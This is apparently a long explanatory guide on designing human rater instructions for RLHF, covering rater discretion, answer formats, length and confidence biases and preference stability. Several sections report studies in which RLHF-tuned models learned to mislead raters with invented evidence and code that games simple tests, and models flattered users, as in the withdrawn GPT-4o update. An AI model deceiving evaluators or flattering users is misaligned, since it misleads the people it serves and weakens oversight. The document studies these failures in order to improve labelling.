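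The narrow question also affected what the policy learned. Bai and colleagues report that many early versions of the policy gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. They thought they had trained too hard on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness, and partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts. They also note that their models never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request looks like beyond the first turn of a conversation. In the harmlessness task, raters picked the worse response at each turn, so the data contained few examples of a conversation going well.

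### How much room do raters have?

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure discretion, the freedom that raters have in applying principles. The method compares two responses on one principle at a time. If at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other, the principles are in consensus. If two principles favour different responses, they conflict. For example, when someone feels ill, "Take an aspirin" may be more helpful, while "See a doctor" better follows the principle of referring people to experts. If no principle favours either response, the principles are indifferent.

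Raters have to use discretion when principles conflict or are indifferent. When there is a consensus, the principles have already settled the answer, so Buyl and colleagues call a choice against it arbitrary:

arbitrariness = choices against the consensus / all choices made where there is a consensus

They applied this to the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data and to PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University. They used 21 principles that another project had collected from the public, and GPT-4o judged which response did better on each. Principles conflicted in roughly 15–20% of pairs. Raters went against the consensus 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data. In PKU-SafeRLHF, raters did so 14.4% of the time for overall preferences, 14.0% when judging safety and 20.0% when judging helpfulness.

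Much of this may not be carelessness. The raters never saw the 21 principles, one of which was "be helpful", and Anthropic asked them only about harm. If two responses are equally harmless and one is more useful, that principle alone creates a consensus, and a rater who ignores helpfulness, as instructed, will seem arbitrary about half the time. GPT-4o's judgements are also questionable. When choosing between whole responses in Anthropic's data, GPT-4o went against its own consensus less than 1% of the time, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 9.3% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 15.6%. The 28.9% therefore combines raters' mistakes, GPT-4o's mistakes and a mismatch between the principles and the question.

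The same method can show which principles raters favour when two conflict. Buyl and colleagues gave each principle a weight, using the formula that reward models use for responses. The difference between two weights predicts how often a rater sides with each principle. Anthropic's raters gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom, though no principle prevailed every time. A designer who had intended a different order could see from such weights that the instructions needed to include it.

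*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) draws on hermeneutics, the study of interpretation, to argue that no list of principles can remove the need for discretion in applying it. A principle such as "avoid harm" doesn't settle which facts of a case matter, how broadly to read "harm", or how to weigh the principle against others. Somebody has to decide, and unless the rater or the instructions record how, people using the label can't see how the decision was made.

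OpenAI's exception shows that Razeghi is right, because raters had to judge what counted as "slightly" less truthful, and a rule defining "slightly" would contain other words that needed interpreting. Instructions can still make disagreements much rarer. In Röttger and colleagues' hate-speech experiment, raters with detailed guidelines agreed far more often than raters with a short definition. Razeghi himself wants discretion to be traceable, consistent and open to criticism. A designer can settle the most common conflicts, keep a list of decided cases for raters to consult, and ask raters which criterion decided each remaining conflict.

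### Should raters reward results or decisions?

Suppose a person buys a lottery ticket and wins. The result is excellent, but buying the ticket was a poor decision because most tickets lose. A rater asked how well this person behaved could reasonably say "well" or "badly", depending on whether they think people deserve credit for good results or for good decisions.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether designers can steer raters towards one answer or the other. Their raters compared short drives by a delivery van in a simple grid world. The van lost 1 point for each move, gained 1 for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching the destination, which ended the drive.

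Suppose the van starts five moves from its destination. In clip A it drives three moves away and picks up a coin. In clip B it drives three moves towards the destination.

| | Score in the clip | Most it can still earn | Best possible final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | −3 + 1 = −2 | 50 − 8 = 42 | 40 |
| Clip B | −3 | 50 − 2 = 48 | 45 |

Clip A has the higher score so far, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call partial return, but clip B shows better decisions. The researchers measure decision quality by regret, which is the best final score available at the start minus the best still available after the van's moves. The best score at the start is 45, so the regret is 5 for clip A and 0 for clip B. Most RLHF research assumes that people choose by partial return. If people actually choose by regret, the algorithm will learn the wrong rewards from their labels. For example, it would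 infer from a preference for clip B that the coin is worth nothing or even loses points.

This difference mostly disappears when raters judge a single chatbot reply, because the task has no later part to consider. It matters more when they judge part of a long task. A software agent that deletes a customer's old files without a backup may finish sooner than one that makes a copy first, so a rater who looks only at the result so far would prefer the faster agent.

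### Showing scores, training raters and changing the question

The researchers taught every rater the game's rules and point values so that the raters could work out which clip was better by each standard. The researchers then tried three ways of influencing them.

The first intervention displayed each clip's partial return or regret beside it, without telling raters to use it. This isn't practical in real projects, where nobody knows the true scores, but it tests whether people can be influenced at all. The second taught raters to calculate one of the two quantities and had them practise on example pairs with feedback. The third changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

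The table gives the share of choices that matched each standard.

| Method | Standard | Raters (method / control) | Control | With method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing scores | Score so far | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing scores | Decisions | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Score so far | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Decisions | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Score so far | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
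| Training, then a new game | Decisions | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question only | Score so far | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Question only | Decisions | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Training raters and showing them scores each had a statistically significant effect for both standards. The new question wording worked only for the score-so-far standard. One likely reason is that the control groups in the training and question experiments already matched the decision standard about 70% of the time, which left less room for improvement.

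Training raters to calculate regret in one game also failed to make them better at judging decisions in a second game, in which a spaceship flew to Earth and the point values were different. Training on the score so far did carry over. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired the raters. Those who learned about regret reported more difficulty focusing than those who learned about the score so far (2.4 compared with 1.2 on a seven-point scale) and less confidence in their calculations.

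The wording can also move raters towards a standard the researchers did not intend. In a version with tunnels that moved the van to a random place, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get raters to count luck as part of the result. The answers instead moved significantly towards judging decisions, which ignores luck, and did not move significantly towards the intended standard. The researchers had chosen the questions by proposing several and voting on them, not by testing them on raters.

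Labels that better fit the algorithm's assumption usually taught it to drive better. Labels from the group trained on the score so far were an exception. They led to comparatively poor driving because such labels can leave the true point values uncertain.

There are reasons to treat the numbers with caution. The trained groups also got a new question, such as "which path has the highest score so far?", so the experiment can't separate the effects of the lessons and the question. The researchers discarded the data of 33 of the 60 people in the question experiment, mostly because they had not understood the game or had not paid attention. The significance tests treat hundreds of choices as independent, although only nine or ten people per group made them, so the results look more certain than they are. The task also differs from judging conversations, because each path on a grid with coins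 has a correct score and a conversation doesn't.

The experiments therefore suggest that people will adopt a standard if someone explains it and it is easy to apply, but that chatbot designers who change a few words should test the effect rather than rely on what the words seem to mean.

### Choosing an answer format

If raters must choose between two responses, those with no preference have to guess, and their guesses add noise. Allowing ties avoids this, but developers often don't use the ties they collect. OpenAI encouraged its InstructGPT raters to mark ties, then dropped the tied pairs before training the reward model, although a tie is evidence that the two responses' scores should be close.

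OpenAI also had raters rank four to nine responses at once instead of comparing two. Ranking K responses gives K × (K − 1) / 2 comparisons, so four responses give six and nine give 36. Ranking saves time, but the 36 comparisons are much less informative than 36 independent judgements. When OpenAI mixed them into the dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted the training data.

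Developers could instead ask raters to score each response. The usual argument for comparisons is that people find them easier and answer them more consistently. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) compared the two formats on 720 pairs from Anthropic's data. Thirty-three computer science students rated single responses from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose between the same responses or said that neither was better. Two students judged each item. They agreed on which response was better about as often in both formats, with a kappa of 0.38 for ratings and 0.40 for choices.

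But the formats often gave different labels. When Dsouza and Kovatchev turned each student's ratings into a choice, it matched the same student's direct choice only 60% of the time. In 12% of cases the preferred response was reversed, and in the other 28% the student had a preference in one format but not in the other. The items that caused strong disagreement also differed between formats. Some of the mismatch is probably ordinary inconsistency, which the study couldn't measure because no group used the same format twice. The instructions also left "quality" undefined, so students may have judged different qualities each time.

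Another option is to ask about each criterion separately. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) does this for models that handle images as well as text. Its raters score helpfulness from 0 to 3 and ignore safety completely, so a dangerous but thorough answer can score 3, while a refusal without detail scores 0. Each number then has a clear meaning, and the developer can change the balance between helpfulness and safety without collecting new labels. But someone has to choose that balance, and Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment showed that adding up separate judgements can give a different verdict from asking raters for one directly. Some overall choices are therefore worth collecting as well.

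Asking raters to write down the reasons for their choices can reveal problems that the choices alone don't show. If raters say they chose a response because it "has sources", a designer can find out whether they opened the links. But writing takes time, and people may invent a reason after choosing. Ticking reasons on a short list is quicker and the answers are easier to count, but raters may pick a listed reason when their real one is missing.

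Raters' preferences can change depending on whether they read or hear the same responses. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had one group read pairs of chatbot responses to 100 prompts from PRISM and another group hear a synthetic voice speak the same words. Raters scored each response on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", then chose one of the pair or marked a tie. About nine people read each response and about nine heard it.

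The average ratings from readers and listeners were higher for the same response on only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would give. Noise explains part of the disagreement, especially when the two responses were nearly equal, and agreement rose when Broukhim and colleagues counted only larger differences. But the averages were fairly reliable, at 0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio on a scale where 1 means no noise. By a rough calculation, averages this reliable would agree on nearly four prompts in five if readers and listeners had the same preferences. The expected agreement is probably lower, because two responses to the same prompt are harder to tell apart than responses to different prompts.

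Both groups rated longer responses higher, but length mattered more to readers. Both also rated the second response about 2.6 points out of 100 higher than the first, so designers should randomise the order. Developers of voice assistants should be wary of training on labels from people who read the responses.

### When raters know they are training an AI

Raters may answer differently when they know what their answers are for. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, so rejecting an unfair offer costs the second player money.

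The researchers told some players that their decisions would teach an AI to play. WashU, where the researchers work, reports that in five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 participants each, players who thought they were training an AI were consistently more likely to insist on a fair share, even at a cost to themselves. They kept doing so after hearing that their decisions no longer trained anything.

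This game was played for a few dollars and did not test chatbot ratings. But people who rate chatbots usually know they are training one, and may choose the response they think an AI ought to give over the one they would find useful. For example, a rater who likes blunt jokes might mark them down to teach the model to be polite.

Raters should think about the consequences of their answers if they are judging what a good assistant should do, but doing so biases the data if they are reporting what they enjoy. A designer could measure the effect by telling a random half of the raters that their answers will train a model and the other half that their answers are for a survey, as long as both statements are true. Raters should not switch between the two kinds of work, because the change in behaviour can persist.

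### Do instructions replace raters' values?

One objection to detailed instructions is that they turn human feedback into a slow way of copying the designer's opinions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that their methods don't change people's underlying values, only how people express them. Their own survey gives some reason to doubt this. Raters trained to use the score so far were asked how often they agreed that it identified the better path, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). They averaged 4.2, compared with 6.3 for raters trained to judge decisions. Yet about three-quarters of the choices in each group followed the rule that the raters had learned. People will apply a rule that they only partly accept, and researchers can't detect this from the labels alone.

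This is a serious objection if a company describes the labels as what people prefer, because the rules may have decided many of the answers in advance. The objection doesn't apply if the raters' job is, in Coyne's terms, to extend the designers' judgement.

Leaving the instructions vague doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic's raters had a lot of freedom, and the resulting dataset combined different ideas of harm without recording which was which. It is better to separate instructions that clarify the question from instructions that decide the answer. "Judge this for a user with high blood pressure" clarifies the question and leaves raters to reach their own verdict, while "Always prefer a refusal when the user mentions drugs" decides the answer for them. Definitions fall in between, since defining harm to exclude insults settles some cases in advance.

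A designer can also give some raters only the basic question and compare their choices with those of raters who had the full instructions. If 70% of the first group and 20% of the second prefer a joke, the instructions have changed the result, and the designer should be able to justify the change.

### A specimen instruction

The following instruction is for raters who compare two responses from a general assistant. The notes on the right are for the designer.

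| What the rater reads | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| "Which response should a good assistant give this user? Use the facts about the user shown above." | Asks for a judgement about this user, not the rater's own taste. |
| "An accurate response would not mislead the user about anything that matters to the request." | Makes the mistake about grape seeds a minor one. |
| "A harmful response is likely to injure someone, damage property, help with a crime or demean a group. Ignore far-fetched misuse." | Covers common cases and limits the speculation that OpenAI's raters faced. |
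| "Put avoiding harm first, then accuracy, then helpfulness. A much more helpful response can win despite a small factual mistake, but not on health, law, money or safety." | Settles the most common conflicts. "Small" still needs examples. |
| "If the assistant took several steps, judge what it could have known at the time. A reckless step that happened to work is still a mistake." | Tells raters to judge decisions, not luck. |
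| "Mark a tie if you have no preference. Also tick 'neither is acceptable' if that is true." | Separates good responses from ones that are only less bad. |
| "Tick the reason that mattered most: harm, accuracy, helpfulness, tone or other." | Shows how raters used their discretion. |
| "Your choices will help to train an AI model." | Tells every rater the same thing about the purpose. |

Before using the instructions, the designer should try them on a few dozen pairs, including several for each rule that have a clear right answer. For example, if raters disagree on the pairs that test a rule about money, they may not know whether the rule covers a question about supermarket prices, and an example will help more than another definition. The designer should give each revision a version number and store that number with each label, so that later users know which rules the rater had read.

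## Judging answers that raters cannot check

Raters can follow an instruction to put accuracy first only if they can tell which response is accurate. Suppose a user asks when the Suez Canal opened, and one response correctly gives 1869 while the other gives 1896. A rater who doesn't know the date and doesn't look it up still has to choose, and may pick the response that is longer, more confidently worded or more neatly laid out. These features are surface cues, which a rater can use in place of the quality being judged.

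Surface cues are often useful, since people who sound sure of a date usually know it. But relying on them can bias raters who don't know the answer. Suppose each rater independently knows the right answer 30% of the time and otherwise picks the more confident response. When the confident response is right, raters always choose it. When it is wrong, they choose correctly only 30% of the time. If both situations are equally common, each rater is right 65% of the time. If their mistakes were random, taking the majority vote of three raters would raise accuracy to 72%. In this case, it lowers accuracy to 61%, because the majority is right only 22% of the time when the confident response is wrong.

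### Confidence

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They had five language models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. For some responses, a hidden instruction told the models to be cautious and uncertain, or to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively"; the rest had no such instruction. Crowdworkers marked whether each response contained any of seven kinds of error, including factual ones. The researchers then checked a sample of 300 responses themselves. The table leaves out responses in which the model refused to answer.

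| Tone of the response | Crowdworkers reported a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers got the order backwards, reporting the most errors in the cautious responses, which had the fewest. The cautious responses may have had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. In the assertive responses, the crowdworkers reported about one error for every eleven that the researchers found.

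The researchers checked only about 60 responses in each style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be due to chance. They could see the tone of each response, and they admit that their labels are not strictly unbiased. But neither problem is likely to explain why the crowdworkers missed so many errors. Complex language did not have the same effect. Crowdworkers reported errors about as often in simple responses as in complex ones (5.1% and 4.4%), while the researchers found them more often in the simple ones (25.0% and 18.6%).

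Other crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the responses, and a third group rated how assertive they were. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.68. The cautious instruction also produced the lowest quality ratings, which suggests that tone itself affects them, although the correlation may also arise because good responses sound more assertive. Training on such ratings may therefore make a model sound more assertive.

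### When training makes mistakes more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how well people judged answers from a model before and after it was trained with RLHF. In the reading task, 35 people saw a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (close to 4,000 words), two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases.

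These raters were trained and screened. The readers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the programmers knew Python well. The researchers had started with 45 readers and 20 programmers, given them practice, and dropped those who did badly, were careless or cheated. They also paid more for correct judgements.

The table shows how often raters accepted an answer that was wrong, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

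| Task | What training rewarded | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Arguments that people had tended to believe | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Reading | Responses like those that chatbot users prefer | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in the paper's abstract are in percentage points. In relative terms, raters accepted wrong answers about 60% more often. Their overall approval of the models' answers rose by 6 to 14 points, while the models' accuracy barely improved. In the first reading experiment, raters ended up doing worse than chance, misjudging 58.5% of answers.

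Raters spent at least as long on the tuned model's answers as on the original model's. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the answers had become harder to judge. Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent and used selective or invented evidence. The tuned model's programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, which were usually few and simple. One program passed all four of a rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

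As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. These models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled raters far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the problem.

The models were small even for 2024, and the programming reward was designed to imitate what raters do rather than trained on their labels. Three minutes is also far too short to read the whole passage. So the results don't show how often today's models mislead people who have time to check. But raters with less experience probably wouldn't have done better under the same conditions.

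### Length and formatting

A preference for long responses is harder to interpret than a preference for confident ones, because a longer response may contain more of what the user needs. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares ways of judging quality, the longer of two outputs was the better one in 99.3% of human comparisons. Raters picked the better output only 66.9% of the time, so they can't simply have been choosing the longer one. But the comparisons can't show whether raters who chose correctly were responding to quality or to length.

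To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the weaker output to be longer than the best one. Twelve of the original raters then made 300 judgements between the best output and this new version. A rater who switches to the weaker output may be responding to its length. The researchers warn that this test isn't conclusive, because the longer version may contain more useful analysis, and rewriting an output to reach a word count can change its quality in other ways.

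Other recent studies suggest that raters do prefer longer responses, but often only slightly. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the responses people chose were slightly longer on average than those they rejected, and that length, sentiment and politeness each had limited influence. In *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building reward models for Chinese, raters tended to choose the longer response when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large. Hosking and colleagues similarly found that ratings rose with length until responses became repetitive.

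The preference for longer responses also varies by language. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, people showed it most often in Hindi, judging the longer response more relevant 85.6% of the time. A designer who has measured a small length effect in English should measure it again before using Hindi labels. On average, AI judges favoured long responses more than people did, so they are not a neutral way to measure this effect. When people called a comparison a tie and an AI judge did not, the judge picked the longer response 68.7% of the time.

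Formatting can make a response look better supported than it is. In one reading question from Wen and colleagues, the tuned model defended a wrong answer with made-up statistics formatted as quotations. A rater agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as the reason, although the passage was available to check.

Headings, quotations and numbered steps make good answers easier to use, so raters have good reason to like them. A designer can test whether formatting also affects judgements of accuracy by showing the same words to two random groups of raters, with formatting for only one group. If that group reports fewer factual errors, the formatting is affecting its judgement.

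### Agreement with the user

AI researchers use "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. It matters whether the person rating a sycophantic response is the user it flatters or an outsider reading the conversation.

The strongest evidence about flattered users comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person a model that endorsed what they had done or one that did not. People with the endorsing model rated its responses 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale. Afterwards, they were also about one point more convinced that they had been right and about half a point less willing to make amends.

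Some of these people may have been in the right and deserved the endorsement. Two other experiments, with 1,605 participants, addressed this problem by asking participants to imagine themselves as someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They still rated the endorsing reply higher, by 0.64 points in one experiment and 0.90 in the other. A warm, human-like style made no significant difference to the quality ratings, so friendliness does not explain the result. But Cheng and colleagues compared the endorsing reply only with a disapproving one, not a neutral one, so the difference may partly reflect dislike of criticism.

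Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini with several sets of instructions. One version was told to put accuracy above agreement, one was told to flatter the user heavily, and one had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept arguing for a different answer to a factual question, the accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the flattering one. On questions without this pressure, the versions were about equally accurate.

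In a separate experiment, 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of the versions. They rated the accurate version 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction on average, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version. They also found the accurate version less respectful and less trustworthy. The flattering version did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one already agreed with users a lot.

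These results show that instructions that keep a model truthful under pressure can lower its ratings. A developer who chose between these versions by user satisfaction would reject the most accurate one. The results don't show that people prefer false answers, because the participants never saw the factual questions and the policy questions have no agreed answer. The accurate version may also have disagreed in an unpleasant way.

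People reading someone else's conversation respond differently. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which a total of 586 people read a user's conversation with a chatbot instructed either to flatter the user or to challenge them. Readers who thought the chatbot was obsequious (for example, excessively flattering) tended to rate its information as worse (correlations of −0.27 and −0.33). Those who thought it agreed uncritically showed little or no tendency to do so (−0.08 and 0.00), and those who thought it sounded excited tended to rate its information as better (0.26 in both studies).

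Outsiders seem to give lower ratings to a chatbot that grovels obviously, but not to one that quietly goes along with the user. The evidence is only correlational, and outsiders who found the information poor may have looked for other faults. A better test would have the user and several outsiders rate the same conversation.

Many participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues only imagined being the user, and they still favoured the flattering reply. Asking outside raters to imagine being the user and say how happy they would be with the response may therefore bring back the bias that using outsiders was meant to avoid. Asking them what a good assistant should tell this user is safer.

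### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows that a model can flatter its users when they are also its raters, since their clicks had helped to train it. According to OpenAI's detailed account, the company knew by the Sunday after the release that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and later restored the previous version.

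OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it. Its expert testers had not specifically reported it either, though some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off and some worried about its tone. The company has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and let such problems block a launch, even when users' ratings look good.

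OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the week after the launch, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This may help when users notice the consequences of bad advice. It is less likely to help with a quarrel, because a user may stay satisfied after a chatbot has convinced them that they were right. Cheng and colleagues found that people were also more willing to return to the flattering model, so a developer who measured satisfaction by repeat visits could still reward flattery.

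Users' clicks were still useful. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. However, a user may also click it because a response was correct but unwelcome, so someone has to read a sample of the responses before treating the clicks as evidence of error. Training can turn a mild preference for agreement into much stronger flattery, and how it does so depends on the reward model and optimisation.

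### Do aids for raters work?

More time should help with questions that a careful reader can answer. In the reading task, the correct answers came from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit. But Wen and colleagues didn't vary the limit, so they can't say how much longer their raters needed. Extra time for the people who supply the labels also doesn't guarantee that training won't make a model more misleading. This happened to a model they tuned with a reward model that had learned from people who judged arguments with no time limit.

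Access to sources doesn't ensure that raters use them. Hosking and colleagues told their crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the crowdworkers still missed most of the errors. Lack of time may be one reason. They earned £0.60 for each pair of responses and a median of just over £13 an hour, which implies that they spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error. A designer who wants raters to check should pay for the time and ask them to paste in the sentence that supports or contradicts each important claim, which would also let the designer see whether they checked.

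Crowdworkers in the assertiveness experiment answered a separate question about factual errors, and tone still affected their answers. Asking for separate scores for accuracy and style may therefore not stop one from affecting the other. Hosking and colleagues also included some responses taken from a different prompt. Raters reported more factual errors in these responses, even though a mismatched prompt doesn't make a true statement false. Inattention doesn't explain this, because raters scored the misplaced response lower more than 97% of the time. They seem to have decided that it was bad and then found more faults in it.

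Asking raters separate questions does help somewhat. When crowdworkers gave only an overall score, refusals lowered it far more than factual errors did. Crowdworkers who first had to look for specific errors gave overall scores that reflected those errors more closely. Separate questions can remind raters to consider accuracy, but they don't provide the knowledge needed to identify false statements.

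For length, a designer can use statistics to estimate what raters would have chosen if both responses had been equally long. One method adds a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds of choosing A = (r_A − r_B) + c × (words in A − words in B) / 100

Here c is the advantage, in log-odds, that raters give to each extra hundred words. Suppose that 70% of raters choose A, which is 200 words longer, and that c is 0.2. The log-odds are ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. Length accounts for 0.4 of this, which leaves 0.45. About 61% of raters would therefore choose A if the lengths were equal.

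This correction assumes that the extra words have no value. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that people often want detail and sometimes ask for it. In data like those of *JudgmentBench*, where the better output is nearly always longer, the correction could remove most of the real difference in quality. Developers can also overcorrect. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that some reward models whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length favoured short wrong answers over correct ones. It is safer to estimate c from pairs that differ only in padding, then test the reward model on pairs where the right answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter.

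AI-written critiques could point out errors a rater would miss. Wen and colleagues discuss critiques, automatically written test cases and debates between models as possible aids, but did not test them. They note that most research on such aids has not tried them on subtle, misleading errors. A rater may also be unable to check the critique. Hosking and colleagues cite a study in which people relied too much on AI explanations that were convincing but wrong. A critique is most useful if it suggests a check the rater can do, such as running a program on an empty list.

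Critiques need testing on correct responses as well as wrong ones. Suppose 80% of responses are correct. Without critiques, raters catch 40% of the wrong responses and reject 10% of the correct ones, so they judge 80% of all responses accurately. If critiques help them catch 70% of the wrong responses but also lead them to reject 30% of the correct ones, they judge only 70% accurately.

Automatic checks may fail in the same cases as human raters. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity. It was very good at detecting bad programs from a model that researchers had trained to write them, but little better than guessing on the programs that had misled the raters.

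### Which questions to give untrained raters

A designer can sort questions by the evidence that would show a rater their answer was wrong. Untrained raters can settle a question if that evidence is in the conversation, or in a source or test they can use in the time available. They should not be asked the question if they would need training to understand the evidence or have not been given the necessary facts.

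| Question | Can untrained raters settle it? | What the designer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Which reply to a complaint sounds colder? | Yes | Show both replies and the complaint. |
| Does the summary of a one-page letter include the deadline? | Yes | Show the letter and allow time to read it. |
| When did the Suez Canal open? | With help | Provide a reliable source. |
| Does the linked page support this claim? | With help | Ask for the sentence that supports it. |
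| Does this short program sort every list correctly? | With help | Supply a thorough set of tests, because raters' own tests may be too easy. |
| Is this dose safe for a child with kidney disease? | No | Ask a pharmacist. |
| Was the user right in a quarrel with a friend? | No | Ask instead whether the response considers the friend's side. |

A designer who is unsure whether raters can judge a type of question can find out with a trial. The trial should use pairs with a known right answer in which the wrong response is more confident, longer or more flattering. Raters who depend on these cues will do badly on such pairs, even if they score well on average on ordinary ones. The designer should set a pass mark in advance, such as 80%, and use enough pairs to measure the score precisely. With 50 pairs, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. If raters fail even with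 sources and enough time, the designer needs a different judge for that type of question.

Untrained raters can still help judge answers to technical questions. For example, a pharmacist can remove the responses that recommend a dangerous dose, and the raters can then choose the clearest of the rest.

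## Testing whether a rater's answers are stable

Pairs with a known right answer test whether raters can judge facts, but questions about tone, offence or political balance may have no right answer. A designer can still ask a rater the same question twice. If the answers often differ, a single label is weak evidence of what the rater thinks.

### Answers without settled opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published a study of people who had answered the same political questions on separate occasions. On several issues, their earlier and later answers were only weakly related, as if many of them had answered at random. Survey researchers use the term "non-attitude" for an answer from someone who has no opinion but responds anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can change its results a lot. Well-informed people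 also give non-attitudes when a question is new to them.

The psychologist Paul Slovic described a related problem in 1995. People often form a preference as they answer, based on whatever comes to mind, which depends on the question. For example, they react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% death rate, although the two are equivalent. They may also choose A over B but give B the higher score, as Dsouza and Kovatchev's students sometimes did.

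A rater who picks response A three times out of four has a weak preference for A, even if they construct it afresh each time, and the Bradley-Terry model can use that preference. A non-attitude gives the model nothing to learn. Both make a rater's answers change, so a designer who sees only that the answers changed can't tell whether the rater has a weak preference or a non-attitude.

### Four kinds of answer

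In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this research to preference labels and sort raters' answers into four categories. Their examples are scores, on PRISM's scale of 1 to 100, that one person gave to the same response at different times.

| Category | What it means | Example | What to do with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real attitude | The rater has no preference and answers because the task requires it | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Drop it or give it less weight |
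| Constructed preference | The rater builds a preference from whatever stands out at the time | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the label with caution |
| Measurement fault | The rater misunderstood the task or wasn't paying attention | A response that only repeated the user's question: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
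| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though perhaps not a settled one | A response agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | Train on it |

Ghafouri and colleagues think raters usually have real preferences when one response is clearly better. They expect this to be less often true when raters judge harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

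### Repeating, rewording, reversing and comparing

The simplest check is to show a rater the same item again, after a gap long enough for them to forget their first answer but short enough that their views are unlikely to have changed. In the repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred the same response again in 34 of 46 cases (74%) where they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of 29 (59%) where they had called it "slightly better". With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance. Raters could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a change. Random answers would therefore match less than half the time, so 59% is a little further above chance than it seems.

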